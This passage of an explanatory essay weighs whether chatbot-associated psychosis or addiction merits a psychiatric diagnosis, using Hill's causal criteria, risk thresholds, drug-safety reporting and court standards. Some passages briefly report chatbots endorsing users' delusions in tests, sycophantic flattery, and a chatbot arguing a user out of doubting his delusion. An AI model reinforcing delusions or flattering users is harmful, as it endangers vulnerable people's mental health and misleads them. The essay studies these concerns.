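Supporters can reply that these cases have a new feature, because a chatbot can agree with a delusion and add to it. Older delusions about machines lacked this exchange. James Tilly Matthews, whose case a London apothecary published in 1810, believed that a gang was controlling him with an "air loom", but the loom did not reply to him. Au Yeung and colleagues think the closest precedent is *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on the delusions of another.

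*Folie à deux* is an awkward precedent for a separate diagnosis of delusions involving chatbots, because DSM-5 and ICD-11 both dropped it as a standalone disorder. Nielsen and Osler add that the comparison is only partly accurate, since a chatbot can't be psychotic itself. A new way of developing delusions is worth studying, but it may lead to illnesses that psychiatrists already know.

On present evidence, the case against an official diagnosis is stronger than the case for one. Most of the benefits are available without it, and it would increase the risks of reification and stigma.

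### Allen Frances on chatbot addiction

People who are alarmed about chatbots don't necessarily want new diagnoses. In Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who chaired the DSM-IV task force, compares AI companies to drug cartels. He believes that they design chatbots to hook users, and that some users become so dependent that they lose their relationships and their grip on everyday reality. Yet he considers it "far too early" to add chatbot addiction or chatbot-induced psychosis to the DSM or ICD, because chatbots had been widely available for only three years and there were very few systematic studies. For now, he wants doctors to ask about chatbots whenever a patient's symptoms begin or get worse.

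Frances is more careful about the diagnostic manuals than about addiction. He calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong", but nobody could have observed that in three years. He also interprets users' anger at a less engaging version of ChatGPT as withdrawal. Some of them may have been dependent, but customers often complain when a company changes a product they like. To show withdrawal, researchers would have to follow users who stop and check whether they develop similar symptoms that fade with time.

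### Options short of a new diagnosis

The easiest change is to add questions to the psychiatric assessment. Au Yeung and colleagues propose a "technological history" that covers which chatbots a patient uses, whether by text or voice, for how long and at what time of night. The doctor would also ask whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is sentient, whether it has influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it. Some of these questions match the warning signs that Torous lists, which include conversations of thousands of messages and a belief that the chatbot is sentient.

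Au Yeung and colleagues ask doctors to record positive findings in a structured way. Doctors should record negative findings too. Otherwise, researchers will again be unable to distinguish patients who don't use chatbots from patients who were never asked.

The American Psychiatric Association could also add a specifier, a phrase that gives more detail about an existing diagnosis. Doctors can already diagnose brief psychotic disorder "with marked stressors", for example. A specifier such as "with onset during intensive chatbot use" would let hospitals count cases without claiming a cause or a new illness. The association would need evidence that the specifier was useful. Someone would also have to define "intensive", because five hours a day might be unusual for a retired teacher but normal for a programmer.

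The DSM has a residual category for psychotic illnesses that don't meet the full criteria for any specific disorder. One of its examples is a person whose delusions come from a relationship with someone who is deluded, which is what remains of *folie à deux* in the manual. A committee could add delusions developed with a chatbot as another example, though only for patients who don't qualify for a specific diagnosis such as schizophrenia.

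Finally, the association could list AI-associated psychosis or AI addiction as a condition for further study. Researchers would then have published criteria to test, and doctors would know that the diagnosis was provisional. Prolonged grief disorder moved from this list to full recognition in nine years. Internet gaming disorder was still on the list after 13 years, and its listing had led to dozens of rival questionnaires. A listing for AI addiction would be less likely to lead to so many rival questionnaires if its criteria required functional impairment and a clinician's interview from the start.

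## How much proof each decision needs

Decisions about a claimed AI harm need different amounts of proof because some risk worse mistakes than others. The American Psychiatric Association can wait years for better evidence before it changes the DSM. A psychiatrist admitting a deluded patient has to decide tonight whether to ask about chatbots, and an AI company has to decide which model to release next month.

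### The costs of being wrong

Acting against a suspected harm is worthwhile if:

probability of the harm × loss prevented > cost of acting

Suppose a safeguard does 1 unit of harm by making a chatbot slightly less convenient, and would prevent 50 units of harm if the danger is real. It is worth having if the probability of the danger is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. A new diagnosis might do 10 units of harm through stigma, misdiagnosis and misdirected research, and bring 15 units of benefit if the disorder is real. To justify the diagnosis, the probability that the disorder is real must be at least 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%.

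Someone who put both probabilities at 30% could therefore support the safeguard and oppose the diagnosis without contradicting themselves. In fact the probability is lower for the diagnosis. The safeguard makes sense if chatbots contribute to some cases, but the diagnosis also requires those cases to be a distinct disorder.

These numbers are invented, but writing them down shows where people disagree. One critic of a safeguard may doubt the danger, while another may think the safeguard would work only half the time, which would raise its threshold from 2% to 4%.

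Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, made a similar argument in *The Environment and Disease* (1965). He thought doctors might restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little harm would follow if they were wrong. Fair evidence would be enough for a factory to replace an oil that probably caused cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people give up cigarettes or the fuel they liked to burn at home. Hill also insisted that scientists judge the evidence itself regardless of what depends on it. A psychiatrist who wants safer chatbots doesn't need to exaggerate the danger, because a modest probability of harm is enough to justify making them safer.

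### Would any frightening story be enough?

Even with a 2% threshold, not every vivid story justifies action, because a story should raise the probability of harm only if it would have been less likely to appear had chatbots been harmless. Psychosis is common enough that newspapers would find deluded ChatGPT users whether or not chatbots were harmful. A log in which the chatbot argues a user out of doubting his delusion is more informative.

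By the same calculation, some small precautions aren't worth taking. If 100 scares each had a 1% chance of being right, adopting the 1-unit safeguard against all of them would use 100 units to prevent a loss of 50 on average.

The objection is harder to answer when someone claims an enormous loss. If the possible loss is 10,000 times the loss from taking a precaution, a probability of only 0.01% is enough to justify the precaution, and so is almost any fear. The remedy is to ask for evidence of the loss's size as well as its probability, and to count the losses the precaution could cause. A safeguard that ends a conversation with a suicidal user, for example, could also lead to a death. It also helps if people can undo the decision. A company can remove a break reminder in a day, but the WHO can't easily remove gaming disorder from hospitals, insurance rules and textbooks.

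### Hill's nine considerations

No formula gives the probability that chatbots contribute to psychosis. Hill's lecture offers nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. He refused to turn them into rules and thought none of them indispensable, but later researchers usually treat timing as essential, because a cause has to come before its effect. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects* (2026), which applies Hill's list to weight-loss drugs, also treats timing as essential.

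| Consideration | AI-associated psychosis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: how much more often do exposed people fall ill? | Untested | No study has compared heavy users with similar people who don't use chatbots |
| Consistency: do different methods and places give the same result? | Weak | Reports come from many countries, but they don't measure an association, and some describe the same people |
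| Specificity: does the exposure go with one particular illness? | Weak | The 28 Vanderbilt patients had seven different main diagnoses |
| Temporality: did the exposure come first? | Weak | Heavy use preceded some diagnoses, but early symptoms may have preceded the heavy use |
| Biological gradient: does more exposure bring more illness? | Untested | Nobody has compared rates of psychosis at different levels of use |
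| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Supported | Chatbots endorse delusions in tests, and all-night use costs sleep |
| Coherence: does it fit what is known about the illness? | Weak | Lost sleep and isolation are known risk factors, but Torous saw no wave of patients |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the illness? | Untested | The trials were too small to detect psychosis |
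| Analogy: does something similar have this effect? | Weak | People can take on a deluded partner's beliefs, but a chatbot isn't deluded |

Plausibility is the only one of Hill's criteria with good support here, and Hill thought it depended too much on the knowledge of the day to be essential. The claim hasn't failed the other criteria, because they haven't been tested. Augustin and colleagues write that no reported case has established that AI use caused delusions, and single cases could hardly do so. Experiments, and studies of how strong the association is and whether risk rises with use, would most change the probability that AI use causes delusions, in either direction.

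However, confounding can easily produce a gradient, as Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. People who sleep less have more hours for a chatbot and a higher risk of psychosis, so heavier users could fall ill more often even if chatbots had no effect. They suggest also checking an outcome that the suspected cause can't have affected. For example, researchers could look at psychiatric admissions from before ChatGPT existed. If today's heavy users already had more of them than lighter users, the groups differed from the start.

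Repeating a flawed study won't expose the flaw. Hill's example compared patients having surgery for a stomach ulcer with patients having a hernia repaired. The ulcer patients might report more recent crises at home, but only because a man whose wife has just left him can postpone a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer. Further keyword searches of hospital notes would have the same gaps as the Danish and Vanderbilt searches.

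A small number of cases can be convincing if researchers know how many to expect. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, 11 died of nasal sinus cancer in ten years. National rates predicted less than one death. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill considered the danger proven. Those 11 deaths are stronger evidence of cause than the Human Line Project's 414 cases, because Hill knew how many men had worked at the refinery.

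### Questions, warnings and safer products

Asking patients about AI use needs the least proof. In a region of 1.4 million, roughly 370 people a year have a first episode of psychosis, so spending two minutes on the question with each of them would take doctors about 12 hours a year in total. The answers would be useful even if chatbots never caused psychosis. The London man cited ChatGPT's advice when he refused an antipsychotic, and a doctor who knows about such advice can discuss it.

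*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* concludes that routine questions about AI use appear warranted. Olisaeloka and colleagues also want doctors to ask whether AI use increases with insomnia, intoxication or stress. The first steps they recommend are agreed limits on AI use, more sleep, less drug use and more human support. Most of these steps would be sensible for a person with early psychosis, whatever the cause.

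The harm done by a mistaken public warning depends on what people give up because of it. Parents who believed Wakefield's claims gave up a vaccine against measles, which is a much greater loss than no longer talking to a chatbot at 3 a.m. A health agency could truthfully say that some people have become deluded during long chatbot conversations, that nobody knows how often the chatbot contributed, and that a sudden rise in use combined with little sleep is a reason to see a doctor. That advice is sound whether heavy use is a cause or an early symptom. A warning that "AI causes psychosis" would need far more evidence, and it could frighten people who use chatbots to understand their illness or feel less lonely.

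Product changes cost more, but companies can test them on some users first. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest break prompts, reminders to sleep and quick ways to reach human help. Making chatbots less sycophantic has benefits beyond psychosis, since a flattering chatbot also gives bad advice about a business plan or a rash. Detecting dangerous conversations is a harder choice, because a company has to scan private messages and accept some false alarms.

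In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and makers of companion apps such as Replika. Au Yeung and colleagues report that the attorneys general insisted on stronger action and additional safeguards. The evidence was still early, consisting mainly of press stories, lawsuits, a few case reports and a first version of the Danish records study. It was enough to justify demanding safeguards, but not to support a claim that chatbots were raising the national rate of psychosis. Attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices whether or not they cause a recognised disorder.

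### From a safety signal to a confirmed risk

A reporting system costs more than a break reminder because it needs staff to read the reports. Drug regulators have run such systems for decades. Their analysts check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention psychosis (3%), compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (1%). The proportional reporting ratio is 3. This is a safety signal, but it doesn't mean the drug triples the risk, since nobody knows how many people took it without having psychosis.

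Regulators next read the individual reports, remove duplicates and look for other explanations. If the signal remains, they examine trial data and ask researchers to compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not. They may then dismiss the concern, add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it. They can also act before all the studies are finished.

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing the vaccine's use. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. A case-control study later found that the risk of obstruction was more than 20 times as high in the two weeks or so after the first dose. A pause risked little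 harm in the United States, where rotavirus rarely killed. In poor countries, where it killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, the same 15 reports might have justified a different decision.

Other signals are not confirmed. In 2023 the European Medicines Agency began examining reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking semaglutide and similar drugs for diabetes or weight loss. In April 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link.

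Parts of a comparable system for AI existed by late 2026. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which Au Yeung and colleagues propose extending to chatbots, already accepts reports about AI sold as a medical device. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

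The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, so a company has to form a view about cause before it reports. The Yellow Card scheme for drugs requires only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm.

Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians, AI companies and regulators combine what they know. Clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, companies see the conversations but lack clinical knowledge, and regulators have legal powers but little information about cases. A useful report would include the model version, the dates and hours of use, sleep, drugs and earlier illness, along with an identifier to catch duplicates. Analysts could then compare models. If psychosis made up 6% of the reports about one model and 2% of those about its rivals in the same months, general publicity about "AI psychosis" would be unlikely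 to explain the difference.

### Criteria, laws, insurance and diagnosis

Research criteria are worth drafting if different raters can use them to pick out the same patients. The Vanderbilt raters agreed on 86.1% of their classifications before a colleague settled the rest. That is promising, but they belonged to one team and would have agreed on some cases by chance. The main danger is that people will treat a provisional category as an established disorder. Publishing a date for revising the criteria would reduce that risk.

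How much proof a regulation needs depends on what it would take away from people. Au Yeung and colleagues want companies to test models for sycophancy and delusion reinforcement before release and publish the results. This would cost the companies some money and take nothing away from users. A ban on chatbots for teenagers would deprive millions of them of something useful, so it would require good evidence about how many it would protect, which nobody has. Stoller mentions a similar range of proposals for social media, including warning labels, limits on personalised feeds for minors and, in some countries, outright bans for teenagers. The very strong evidence that Hill required for cigarettes is the right standard for the bans, though he added that it didn't have to convince every critic.

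Insurance cover requires proof that a treatment works, as well as proof that people are ill. Suppose a 60-day stay costs $1,000 a day and 74% of clients improve, as in reSTART's early results. If half would have improved anyway, the treatment helps 24 of every 100 clients. Treating all 100 costs $6 million, or $250,000 for each client helped. An insurer could reasonably ask for a controlled trial before paying.

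A formal diagnosis needs the most proof because it assumes the condition is a distinct disorder, and AI-associated psychosis has yet to pass most of Robins and Guze's tests. Its threshold is also high because doctors can get most of the benefits without it. If recognition gave patients effective treatment they couldn't otherwise get, the benefit might be 40 units instead of 15, and the threshold would fall to 25%. This argument from access to treatment is stronger for AI addiction than for psychosis, but it works only if an effective treatment exists.

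### Why courts use a different standard

A civil court has to decide for one side without waiting five years for another study. In most cases, the plaintiff wins if the claim is more likely true than false. This standard follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. If making an innocent company pay is as bad as leaving an injured person without compensation, the threshold is 50%. Convicting an innocent person of a crime is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

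Statistics about a population can help a court judge one person's case. *Plasma Levels of Polychlorinated Biphenyls, Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma, and Causation* equates a relative risk above 2 with a probability of more than 50% that the exposure caused the illness. The formula is:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

If heavy chatbot use multiplied the risk of psychosis by 2.25, the probability that it caused a given heavy user's psychosis would be 56%, and that user could just meet the civil standard of proof. If it multiplied the risk by 1.5, the probability would be 33%. Chatbot use would have caused the illness of one in three heavy users with psychosis, but none of them could win in court on the statistics alone. A regulator would still have good reason to act. The formula assumes that researchers have accounted for confounding, and it can miss people who would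 have become psychotic anyway but did so earlier because of the chatbot.

Courts also admit evidence that a diagnostic committee would consider incomplete. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on whether 11 experts could testify that social media can harm young people. The companies objected that neither the DSM nor the ICD recognises social media addiction. Kuhl held that this alone did not exclude an expert who believes it exists, and that the companies' lawyers could raise it in cross-examination. She drew on an earlier ruling in a cancer case that the first victims of a new hazard should not be denied a hearing in court because the medical literature is incomplete.

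Under Californian law, judges exclude clearly unreliable expert opinions but do not settle scientific disputes. In a case about a diabetes drug, for example, the courts excluded an expert who had inferred causation from a single trial, whose researchers had warned that the finding might be due to chance. Law360's *Courts must stick to the science on digital addiction claims*, a law firm's article that is sceptical of such lawsuits, acknowledges that courts elsewhere have differed over whether to exclude testimony about a condition because it is not in the DSM.

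### The trial of Meta and YouTube

The first of these cases to reach a verdict concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She said compulsive use had contributed to her depression and distress about her body. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

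The experts disagreed about addiction. Anna Lembke, the Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Kaley, told the jury that about 40% of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic now had social media addiction (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*). Kara Bagot, an adolescent addiction psychiatrist, put the share at 25% to 30% in a study of nearly 12,000 young people. Lembke's figure comes from a clinic for people with addictions, so it can't describe teenagers in general. Bagot's is so high that it must include many young people far less affected than Kaley, whose use reached 16 hours in a day.

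Lembke's method also has a familiar weakness. According to Kuhl's ruling, she endorsed a questionnaire based on the provisional DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder. She defines addiction as compulsive use despite harmful consequences, but such consequences are one of several criteria on her working list, and a patient doesn't have to meet all of them.

Bagot was the only professional who had diagnosed Kaley with social media addiction. Alison Pratt, a therapist who treated Kaley for five years, blamed a mix of family conflict, bullying, school, the pandemic and social media. Pratt did not mention social media in her notes from one session in January 2021, but three months later Kaley named it as one reason for her panic attacks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other executives denied designing their platforms to be addictive.

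On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded Kaley $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jurors had to decide only whether the companies had been a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether they had created them. Good Morning America reports that the jurors split ten to two on every question, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil trial. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, a claim that didn't depend on addiction.

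Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta had already argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. No appeal court appears to have ruled on the verdict by early December. In a separate dispute, a Californian appeal court declined in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

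The verdict is evidence that ten jurors, after five weeks of testimony, thought negligent design had contributed to one woman's suffering. They did not have to decide where heavy use ends and addiction begins, whether two clinicians would diagnose the same patients, or whether the condition differs from depression. The chatbot lawsuits may produce similar verdicts with the same limits. If Kaley lost on appeal, that wouldn't disprove social media addiction either, because the judges could overturn the award under Section 230 without considering whether she was ill.
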